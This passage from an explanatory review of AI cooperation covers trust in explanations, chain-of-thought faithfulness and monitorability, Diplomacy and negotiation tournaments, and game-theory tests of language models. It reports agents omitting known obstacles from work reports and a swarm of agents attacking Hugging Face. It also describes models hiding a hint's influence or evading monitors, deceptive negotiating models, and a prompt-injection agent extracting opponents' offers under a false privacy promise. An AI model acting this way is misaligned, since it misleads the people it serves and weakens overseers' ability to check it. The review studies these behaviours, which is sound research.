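That average combines two opposite effects. For the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If a system is right in 84 cases out of 100, a gain of one percentage point in those cases cancels out a loss of about five points in the other 16, though a doctor or judge might care much more about those 16.

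One of the researchers, not the system, wrote the explanations for the law questions, using a book of practice questions to help write a short argument for every possible answer, right or wrong. People still became more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a good argument. The arguments contained no information about how the system worked, so they must have worked by being persuasive.

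With the book reviews, by contrast, when the system was wrong, people who saw its explanation did about 5 per cent better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could judge these reviews correctly by themselves, so they noticed the system's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

The team also tried to discourage blind trust by explaining the two most likely answers whenever the system was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain recommendations less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Participants' ratings were a poor guide to how much the method helped them. They liked the version with explanations written by experts. Among people judging beer reviews, 70 per cent of its users called the assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the confidence score.

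### Combining the results of many experiments

Two large reviews, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) and *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), compare people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. They use Hedges' $g$ to compare results across different tasks. It is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. A value of 0.5 means that one average is half a standard deviation higher than the other.

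| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| When the AI gave explanations | No significant difference | Larger gains over people alone |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than its better member would have done alone. In the 2024 review, pairs scored 0.46 above the better member when that was the person, and 0.54 below when it was the AI. One experiment shows both patterns. People identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, people managed 55 per cent and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. Vaccaro and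 colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the machine.

The 2024 review found no significant benefit from explanations and suggested that researchers spend less time on them and more on how to divide work between people and machines. That finding combines many kinds of explanation, so some may have helped while others did harm.

Explanations did better in the 2026 review, but only in comparison with people working alone, which is the comparison Bansal and colleagues had warned about. If the AI is the stronger partner, an explanation that makes people defer to it will raise their scores even if it teaches them nothing about when the AI is wrong. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat the link as something to test further, not as evidence of cause. They used AI agents to find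 the papers and extract the numbers, and checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Dividing the work was linked to better results on both comparisons, which makes it a more promising lead than explanation.

### Trust without accuracy

These results support a serious objection to explanations, that a machine can win trust by sounding reasonable without helping anyone decide better. People did not decide significantly better even with the expert explanations, which they preferred. This weakens the reply that the explanations were poor, although highlighted words are a crude kind of reason and participants in an early trial by Bansal and colleagues asked for something better.

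A more convincing reply is that an explanation helps when it is easier to check than the answer. If a navigation program reports that a bridge is closed, the driver can look that up. But checking a persuasive argument for one answer to a logic question takes nearly as much work as answering the question. The result for book reviews fits this idea, since people could easily see when the system had misread a review, but the experiment did not vary how easy the explanations were to check.

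The objection is also much weaker against announcements of plans, which did help people and S# to cooperate. A partner can see whether the machine does what it announced and stop believing it if it doesn't, whereas a stated reason is seldom so easy to check.

The system in Bansal and colleagues' experiment gained nothing when people believed its mistakes, but a machine that bargains for its owner might gain a great deal from misleading people. Programs have already sent deceptive messages in the board game Diplomacy. Such a machine could exploit people with arguments that raise their trust without raising their accuracy, so it matters much more whether its stated reasons are the real ones.

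### Whether written reasoning mentions what influenced the answer

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones by asking it a question, then asking again with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A, the hint probably changed its answer. They then check whether the model says in its reasoning that the hint influenced it.

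*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did this with 12 models that anyone can download and run. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, giving 41,832 answers in total. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The worst model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 39.7 per cent of such cases, and the best in 89.9 per cent. For hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with people, the average was 53.9 per cent. A partner's opinion may therefore change a model's answer without appearing in the model's reasoning.

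The differences had more to do with a model's family and training than with its size, so developers may be able to improve the result. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so people who read only the answer would usually miss the hint's influence. Young suspects that models suppress the information, though final answers are also shorter and have less room for it.

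These percentages depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. A model may mention the professor's opinion without indicating that it affected the answer. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The large gap between the best and worst models is therefore better evidence than any exact score.

Zaman and Srivastava object that such tests count incomplete explanations as false. A few sentences cannot describe everything that happens inside a model, so an omission doesn't prove that the rest is untrue. They ran other tests on reasoning that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In another, they made the model unlearn a single step of the reasoning. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that had failed the hint test passed one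 of these other tests.

They also generated many explanations for the same question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. For one small model and the professor's hint, this happened nearly 90 per cent of the time with 16 explanations. When the hint was hidden in the formatting of the question, generating more explanations made little difference.

The other tests do show that the written reasoning often helps produce the answer. But a bad argument for the professor's choice could pass them too, because removing it might also change the answer. Repeated attempts are even less reassuring for someone who will read only one explanation. If each attempt has a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

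$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

For cooperation, an omission can matter as much as a falsehood. An estate agent who recommends a house for its garden without mentioning a commission from the seller has given an incomplete explanation. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that failing to mention a hint is not enough to prove written reasoning unfaithful, not that all written reasoning is faithful.

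### How far people could monitor reasoning in 2026

Even incomplete reasoning can help people supervise a machine. Researchers call a model's reasoning monitorable if someone who reads it can reliably detect misconduct. If a model writes down a plan to cheat, its reasoning is monitorable even if it omits much of what led to the plan. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal far more misconduct than watching only its actions and answers.

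Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to avoid detection. OpenAI also found Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, it received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misconduct. If the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop could have occurred because Astra's reasoning revealed less.

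According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI's researchers attributed the decline since GPT-5 to greater capability, changes in design and training, and pressure to save computing power. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor, but the extra text takes more time and money. The researchers found that models with more control over their written reasoning were not always better at avoiding detection, so they treat this control as an indirect sign of risk.

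Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would go further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, called for an industry-wide standard. A basis for one already existed in a 2025 paper, co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that asked developers to measure and report monitorability. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the European Union's code of practice calls for such a report to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI describes preserving monitorability as a "core goal", but says that developers also need ways of checking models that don't rely on reading their reasoning.

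### Accounts after something goes wrong

After an accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating. If Anna could convince Ben that her defection was an accident, he could cooperate in the next round and end the cycle. But someone who defected on purpose would give the same explanation and keep the extra points, so an apology can restore cooperation only if Ben can check it.

For a language model agent, the saved reasoning can be part of that check. When a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside investigators had to work out what the agents were trying to do. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one of the inquiries, wrote that missing reasoning transcripts would have badly hampered the work. The investigators did not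 have to rely on the agents' own account of events. Less readable reasoning would therefore make incidents harder to investigate as well as to prevent.

Most accounts are more ordinary, such as an agent's report that it has finished a job. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that these later models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Suppose an agent reports that it has moved a company's customer records to a new system, but omits that it could not read 200 of them. Even if every statement in the report is true, a company that relies on it will lose those records when it deletes the old system.

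## Tournaments: negotiation in ordinary language

An agent gains nothing by leaving 200 unreadable records out of its report, but a negotiator often gains by withholding information, such as the highest price it would pay. To see how programs behave when they have this incentive, researchers have entered them in tournaments where they bargain in ordinary language with partners whose interests only partly match their own.

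### The rules of Diplomacy

The oldest of these contests uses Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each control a European power. Thirty-four of the map's 75 regions are supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Before each move, the players talk privately in pairs, then all submit orders for their armies and fleets at the same time.

A unit can move, stay where it is, or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. If one French army attacks a region occupied by one German army, the result is a standoff. With support from an English unit, France has two against one and takes the region. France therefore needs England's help, but no rule obliges England to keep a promise, and France learns whether England kept it only when all the orders take effect.

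*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), an article by a team at Meta, describes test games in which the players split the score if nobody won outright by a fixed date. Each player's share was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held. If five players finish with 12, 10, 6, 4 and 2 centres and the other two have none, the squares add up to 300, so the leader gets 144/300, or 48 per cent, and the runner-up gets 33 per cent.

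The shares always add up to 100 per cent, so allies can gain only at the expense of the other players. Diplomacy is therefore a good test of whether a program can form alliances, but not of whether it would help all the players.

The 2021 *Nature* comment on cooperative AI proposed Diplomacy as a test of cooperative skill. By the Meta team's account, it did so because players have to cooperate even though their goals partly conflict. The game raises problems of trust, credible communication and commitment, and researchers can compare what players promised with what they did.

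### How Cicero planned its moves

In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in English. According to Meta's *CICERO* (2022), the program predicts what everyone will do, improves its plan, writes several possible messages, and then filters them.

For the first step, Cicero used a model trained on records of human games to predict moves from the board and the conversation so far. Such a model is easy to exploit if it also chooses the moves. A rival might write, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In the records, people wrote such messages only after reaching an agreement, so the model might move the unit even if there was no agreement and the move was a blunder.

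Cicero therefore adjusted the predictions with a planning method called piKL. Let $\tau_i(a)$ be the probability that a person in player $i$'s position would choose action $a$, and let $Q_i(a)$ be the action's expected value given what the others will probably do. The method looks for the strategy $\pi_i$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi_i(a)\,Q_i(a) - \lambda \sum_a \pi_i(a)\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}.$$

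The first sum is the expected value of the strategy. The second measures how far the strategy strays from human play, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty for straying. The best strategy has a simple form:

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\,\exp\left[\frac{Q_i(a)}{\lambda}\right].$$

Suppose people in some position attack 20 per cent of the time and hold the other 80 per cent, and that attacking is worth 0.3 and holding 0.2.

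| Weight $\lambda$ | Probability of attacking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% |

The program plays almost like a person when the weight is large and nearly always picks the more valuable move when it is small. Cicero repeated the calculation for all the players because the value of each player's move depends on what the others do.

Meta's researchers had already tested the method in a version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), a program with a penalty weight of 0.1 predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation did and scored much higher. Even a weight of 0.001 produced stronger and more human-like play than planning with no penalty. The penalty helped the program win because a plan is useful only if the people it depends on behave as expected.

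Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined a version of piKL with self-play. They entered the resulting program, Diplodocus, in a silent tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Two versions of Diplodocus scored higher on average than every other participant who played more than two games.

### How Cicero wrote its messages

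Cicero's language model learned first from internet text and then from conversations in more than 40,000 online games. The records did not include the players' intentions, so Meta's team used software to infer which moves the sender and recipient of each message were likely to make. The model then learned to write messages that fitted a given set of moves. For example, if Cicero was playing as France and the plan was for England to support its move into Burgundy, it might write to England, "Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?"

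The filters discarded messages that made no sense, didn't match the plan or would have hurt Cicero's position, but they missed some. In one game, Cicero asked Italy to move to Venice and later contradicted itself.

Like S#, then, Cicero used one plan to produce both its moves and its messages, but it could discuss anything on the board.

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online Diplomacy league between August and October 2022. Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game. No earlier program had reached human level in the full version of Diplomacy, which includes negotiation.

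The league's players didn't know that one of them was a program. Meta's team wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human and expected people to treat a known machine differently. In earlier silent games, several players had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. The team told the players afterwards and asked for their consent before publishing their conversations.

### Whether Cicero won by cooperating

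Meta credited much of Cicero's success to its skill with people, and said that people often preferred working with Cicero to working with other players. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) argued that Cicero won mainly through tactics.

The researchers ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20, but its copies filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games even with no advantage. Better evidence of its strength is that it finished with more supply centres than people did as each of the seven countries. The gap ranged from 0.2 centres for Italy to 6.9 for Austria.

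To isolate the effect of language, the team had Cicero play 180 games against itself. In each game, only three of the seven copies could send messages. Copies limited to messages about moves did best, but their advantage over copies that sent random messages from old games was only about 0.2 supply centres, too small to distinguish from zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 supply centres.

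This experiment shows that copies of Cicero gain little by talking to each other. They may have little to talk about, since each can already predict what a copy of itself will do. But in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Diplomacy programs that could exchange proposals in a fixed format won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical programs that could not.

The games with people provide more direct evidence. Before each round of talks, players entered the moves they were planning. If a player then adopted someone else's suggestion that had not been in the plan, the team counted it as successful persuasion. Suggestions to human players succeeded 21.1 per cent of the time when they came from other people and 10.9 per cent when they came from Cicero. Distrust of machines may explain some of this gap, because these players knew there were programs in the game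 and became quite good at recognising them.

These results, together with Diplodocus's success without messages, make tactics the better explanation for most of Cicero's victories. Cicero's messages may still have helped in the original league, where nobody was on guard against a machine.

### Whether Cicero deceived people

Cicero, like S#, had no separate step for inventing a lie, but it kept revising its plan during the talks. If it promised to support England, then found a better move and didn't tell England, it left England with a false belief. Wongkamjan and colleagues count such cases as deception because they change what the listener believes and does. People who think deception requires an intention to mislead would disagree.

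The team used software to compare promised moves with actual ones, and also asked players to mark messages they thought were lies.

| | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient suspected a lie | 14.4% of messages | 7.1% of messages |
| Software detected a broken commitment | 0.76% of messages | 1.5% of messages |

People suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected each other, but the software flagged it for breaking its word about half as often as it flagged them. However, about half of the cases the software flagged were not broken commitments, and it could not detect a player who betrayed a general promise of alliance. The comparison is reasonable evidence that Cicero was not unusually treacherous by the standards of Diplomacy, but weak evidence that it was more honest than people.

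Players also marked their own lies, which made up about 5.3 per cent of their messages to Cicero (273) and 2 per cent of their messages to each other (45). They seem to have had fewer scruples about misleading a program than a person, as in the experiments where people exploited a cooperative machine.

Meta's team acknowledged a different danger, that a program could learn to steer the person it is talking to. One of Cicero's filters favoured messages likely to make the recipient act in Cicero's interest, and such messages can be manipulative even when they describe the sender's plan accurately. This kind of persuasion is ordinary in a board game, but the team noted that someone could use similar technology to cheat people out of money.

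### Alliances in a simpler game

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) considered Diplomacy so complex that planning ability matters more than skill with allies. They designed a simpler conquest game, based on Risk, for four players on a map of 12 territories. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions and can see only their own territories and those next to them. On each turn, a player may open one private conversation of up to eight messages and may send troops to help an opponent. As in Diplomacy, agreements are not binding.

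The team ran more than 1,100 games with over 16,000 private conversations. In 82 of these games, one person played against three language models. The team then replayed the same starting positions with a model in the person's place. People won 41.5 per cent of their games, compared with 22 per cent for the average model and 44.6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the study.

| | People | Average model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
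|---|---|---|---|
| Offers accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Separate agreements in each deal | 1.52 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
| Promises of troops per 100 deals | 6 | 38 | 52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People made simpler deals and seldom promised to strengthen an opponent. O'Neill and colleagues also describe them as significantly less reliable partners than the models, but this is true only in comparison with Gemini. The difference from the average model could easily be due to chance, and the difference in accepting first offers is just short of statistical significance. All 40 participants came from one university, which also limits how far the results apply to people in general.

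The models may agree so readily because they were trained to be helpful assistants, and O'Neill and colleagues note that this training conflicts with the demands of a competitive game. An assistant that accepts the first offer is pleasant to deal with, but its owner may get worse terms.

The team next gave a model different instructions and left its three opponents unchanged.

| Instruction or restriction | Games won |
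|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Only one negotiating partner | 16.7% |
| Press for better terms | 30.9% |
| Seek more troops from opponents | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

Removing negotiation nearly halved the win rate, so talking was much more valuable here than in Cicero's games against itself. The model won most often when it was instructed to deceive. It then sent a deceptive message in 83 per cent of its negotiations, up from 21 per cent, and kept 62 per cent of its agreements, down from 71. But it won only about three more games out of 162 than a model told simply to bargain harder, so the experiment provides no good evidence that lying works better than making tougher demands.

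### Creating value and claiming it

Only one player can win a game of conquest, but in most commercial negotiations both sides can gain. Negotiation researchers distinguish creating value (increasing the total benefit of a deal) from claiming value (getting a larger share of it).

Suppose a landlord and a tenant are negotiating the length of a lease and whether the tenant may keep pets. For the landlord, a long lease is worth 8 points and refusing pets is worth 2. For the tenant, keeping pets is worth 8 points and a short lease is worth 2. Meeting halfway on an issue gives each side half its points for that issue.

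| Agreement | Landlord | Tenant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, no pets | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Halfway terms on both issues | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Two years, pets allowed | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| One year, no pets | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the difference on each issue wastes 6 points, though it looks fair. Each side does better by giving way on the issue it cares less about, a trade that negotiators call logrolling. To find this trade, each side has to learn what the other wants, but a landlord who reveals that she barely minds pets may get less in return for allowing them.

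The landlord could hold out for all 10 points, but the tenant might walk away. Since the better trade would give her 8 points, holding out raises her expected score only if he accepts more than 80 per cent of the time. Even when he accepts, she gets 2 points more than under the trade and he gets 8 fewer. A sale where price is the only issue offers no such trade, because once the two sides have decided to deal, every pound one of them gains comes from the other.

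### Why warm negotiators did well

According to the business school MIT Sloan (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. To find out what makes such agents effective, a team led by the school's researchers held a tournament modelled on Axelrod's. Participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. The results appeared in the journal *PNAS* in June 2026.

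*Advancing AI Negotiations*, a preprint by Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), describes the tournament's design and analyses about 120,000 of the negotiations. The agents bargained over a rental contract, the terms of a job and the price of a chair, and the first two involved several issues. The judges considered how much value an agent claimed, how much it helped create, what impression it left on the other side and how quickly it reached a deal. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so any differences between them came from their instructions.

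Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertive pursuit of one's own interest.

| | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| How often they reached a deal | More often | No clear difference |
| Points claimed when they reached a deal on several issues | Fewer | More |
| Total value when they reached a deal on several issues | No significant difference | Lower |

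In the negotiations over several issues, warm agents earned more points overall because they reached more deals, not because they got better terms. The standard instructions told every agent that it could walk away, and a negotiation that ended without a deal created no value for either side.

The university's press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose author had told it to be ruthless and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it made few deals from which to claim value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. It reached deals, created value and claimed a good share.

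Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. A tenant with nowhere else to live may keep negotiating even if the landlord is cold.

The results do not prove that warmth caused the deals, because participants wrote their own instructions, and those who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways. The scoring also favoured warmth directly by rewarding agents for leaving a good impression. But the scoring does not explain why warm agents reached agreement more often.

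### What the winner did

The overall winner, "NegoMate", was instructed to write out some notes before it spoke: its role and goals, how much each issue mattered, the price at which it should walk away, what the other side probably wanted, and its choice of strategy. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations. It ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for the impression it left.

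These are standard steps in negotiation textbooks, but people seldom carry out all of them before every meeting, as NegoMate could. It also had safeguards to stop other agents from reading its preparation. People who supervise a machine want to read its reasoning, but if its opponent can read it too, the opponent learns the owner's walk-away price.

The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", exploited opponents without such protection. It used prompt injection, in which one agent sends text that another mistakes for an instruction from its operator. Inject+Voss asked the other agent to list its offers, from its opening bid to its final one, and falsely promised that the answer would stay private. It then rejected anything worse than that final offer. It ranked near the bottom for the impression it left, which kept it from winning the overall title.

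A person would probably have noticed something odd about the request. An agent that bargains well with people may therefore still be easy for another agent to exploit.

### Bargaining for real people

Unlike these agents, those in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) represented people who would have to live with the result. Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. A model first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices and in what style. The agents, each with a budget of $100, then traded for a week in December 2025 without consulting the volunteers.

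In the market where the employees actually carried out the deals, the agents made 186, worth a little over $4,000 in total. Participants rated the fairness of each deal close to 4, on a scale where 4 meant balanced. Forty-six per cent said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got about $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same one for $38.

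The random assignment makes the difference in the number of deals fairly convincing. The price differences are less certain, because the agents chose which deals to make and Opus may have found better opportunities.

Anthropic reports that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Fairness ratings were nearly identical, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. That split is consistent with no preference, but also with a modest one that couldn't be detected in such a small group. Still, a seller who gets $38 for a bicycle has no obvious way to know that another agent would have got $65.

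In Anthropic's experiment, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices. Similar instructions raised the win rate in *Cooperate to Compete*, but that paper tested carefully written instructions in a contest with one winner, while Anthropic's volunteers made brief requests before a friendly sale among colleagues. Anthropic's experiment could also have missed a small effect, since it had only 69 participants, all self-selected employees.

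### Success against particular opponents

The results of a tournament depend on who enters. Inject+Voss did well because other participants had not prepared for its trick, and it would lose that advantage if they read about it before a second tournament. The deceptive model in *Cooperate to Compete* faced three opponents with no instructions to deceive. If all four had been equally deceptive, they could not all have improved their chances, because each game has at most one winner. A company that uses tournament rankings to choose its negotiating agent therefore assumes that its suppliers' agents resemble the entrants.

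It is harder to observe whether an agent negotiates in good faith than whether it succeeds. An agent may keep an agreement because it promised to or only because the agreement benefits it, and its moves would be the same in either case. O'Neill and colleagues looked for deception in the models' written reasoning, which can leave out what influenced a decision. They had no written reasoning from people, so they could compare how often people and models kept their agreements but not how often they intended to.

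A high score also doesn't mean that an agent served its owner well. In the MIT tournament, the organisers decided how many points each issue was worth, whereas a real agent has to find out what its owner cares about. One participant in Project Deal ended up with the same model of snowboard he already owned. His agent had matched his taste, but it lacked the information that he had no use for a second one. An owner may also not want an agent to lie on their behalf, even to get a better price, and none of these scoring systems deducted points for lying.

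## Behavioural tests: language models in cooperation games

In a negotiation, a model's success depends on its eloquence, memory and arithmetic as well as its willingness to cooperate. To study that willingness separately, researchers have language models play simple games from game theory, often without conversation. A program gives the model the rules, the payoffs and a record of both players' earlier choices, which is the model's only information about its partner. The program then asks for the model's next choice, updates the record and repeats the process. Many researchers label the options with neutral letters such as F and J, so that words like "cooperate" don't suggest an answer.

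Researchers compare the model's choices with an equilibrium, with the best reply to a partner that follows a fixed rule, or with what people did in the same game. These standards can differ. In a prisoner's dilemma that both players know will last ten rounds, players in equilibrium always defect, but the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last.

### GPT-4 after a single defection

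*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, on the 144 types of two-player, two-move game. GPT-4 did best overall, winning 85 per cent of the points it could have won if both players had always acted in its favour. It won 99 per cent in games where one outcome was best for both players, and 80 per cent in games where the players needed to choose the same option but preferred different ones. This measure counts only the model's own points, so a model can score well by exploiting its partner.

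The team then examined a prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got nothing. One of GPT-4's partners was a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, then defected in every remaining round. It did the same in most variations of the prompt.

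This harsh response earned GPT-4 90 points, with nothing in the first round and 10 in each of the others, and left its partner with 10. If GPT-4 had returned to cooperation in the second round, it would have earned only 72 and its partner 82. Because the partner never retaliated, the result is better evidence of GPT-4 putting its own points first than of it misreading the situation. With a partner who did retaliate, the same habit could reduce both players to 5 points a round.

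GPT-4 began to cooperate again when researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. In the preprint, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), it did so from the third round. People also forgive more readily when they know that a defection may have been an accident.

### Failing to take turns

GPT-4's other weakness was that it did not take turns. In a game much like Anna and Ben's choice of standards, two players got nothing unless they chose the same option. One option paid GPT-4 10 points and its partner 7, and the other paid the reverse. People often settle such a conflict by taking turns, so the researchers programmed a partner that alternated between the options. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time, so it matched its partner in five rounds out of ten and earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 by following the partner.

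When asked to forecast its partner's moves, GPT-4 correctly predicted the alternation from the fifth round, or from the third if it was only observing the game. However, it did not use these forecasts when choosing its own moves. Akata and colleagues therefore made it predict its partner's move before choosing its own, and it then took turns from the fifth round.

In a further test, 195 people each played both games with one version of GPT-4. Those who played the version that predicted first coordinated more often and scored higher in the turn-taking game. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was slightly more common with this version, but people's scores did not differ significantly. People were also more likely to think this version was human.

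### How newer models differ

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models later than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. The models came from seven developers and played 38 games. They were fairly similar at auctions, guessing games and simple coordination, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. The table compares three of the models in games of cooperation, mostly ten rounds long. The prisoner's dilemma used the standard payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0.

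| Share of choices that were cooperative | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 71.5% | 56.2% | 1.5% |
| First round | 99–100% | 86.9% | under 2.7% |
| Last round | 56.9% | 0% | under 2.7% |
| After the partner cooperated | 92.8% | 77.5% | 2.1% |
| After the partner defected | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the last round, when its partner could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated more than half the time in that round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. A partner who expected every cooperative model to behave like Claude would therefore lose points to Gemini in the last round.

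Cooperation also changed between model generations. Among Google's smaller models, it rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's, it fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent in GPT-5 Mini, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Affonso warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. This is a mistake, because by the paper's own figures defection would rise from about 50 to 94 per cent, which is less than double.

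The overall rates are not quite comparable either. The nine most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial of each pairing, while the other 16 also played each other. A model that copies its partner looks less cooperative when its partners defect. The first-round figures avoid this problem, because no player has yet seen its partner's move, and they show an equally wide gap. Affonso's counts for the two sets of trials also add up to more than the stated total, so small differences warrant caution.

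It is harder to tell whether these models are more forgiving than GPT-4. Affonso calls the recent Gemini models grudge-holders because they almost never cooperate just after their partner defects. Tit-for-tat never cooperates then either, but it forgives as soon as its partner cooperates again. Akata and colleagues used a test that distinguishes grudge-holding from tit-for-tat more clearly, in which the partner defects once and then cooperates.

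### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

A high rate of cooperation may be a habit rather than a response to the game. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game that other researchers designed to study climate negotiations. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability $p$.

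An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each expects to keep $40(1-p)$. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only if

$$20 > 40(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At a risk of 10 per cent, players who pay nothing keep 36 units each on average, so paying 20 is not worthwhile. At zero risk, every contribution is wasted.

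The team had six copies of the same model play each game. Four of the five models paid about the same at every level of risk above zero, and four paid even when there was no risk. In the original prompt, the team wrote that the group "must" reach the target but did not give the players a personal goal. The team then tried a neutral prompt with an added statement that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

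| Average paid by each player | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best equal payment for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

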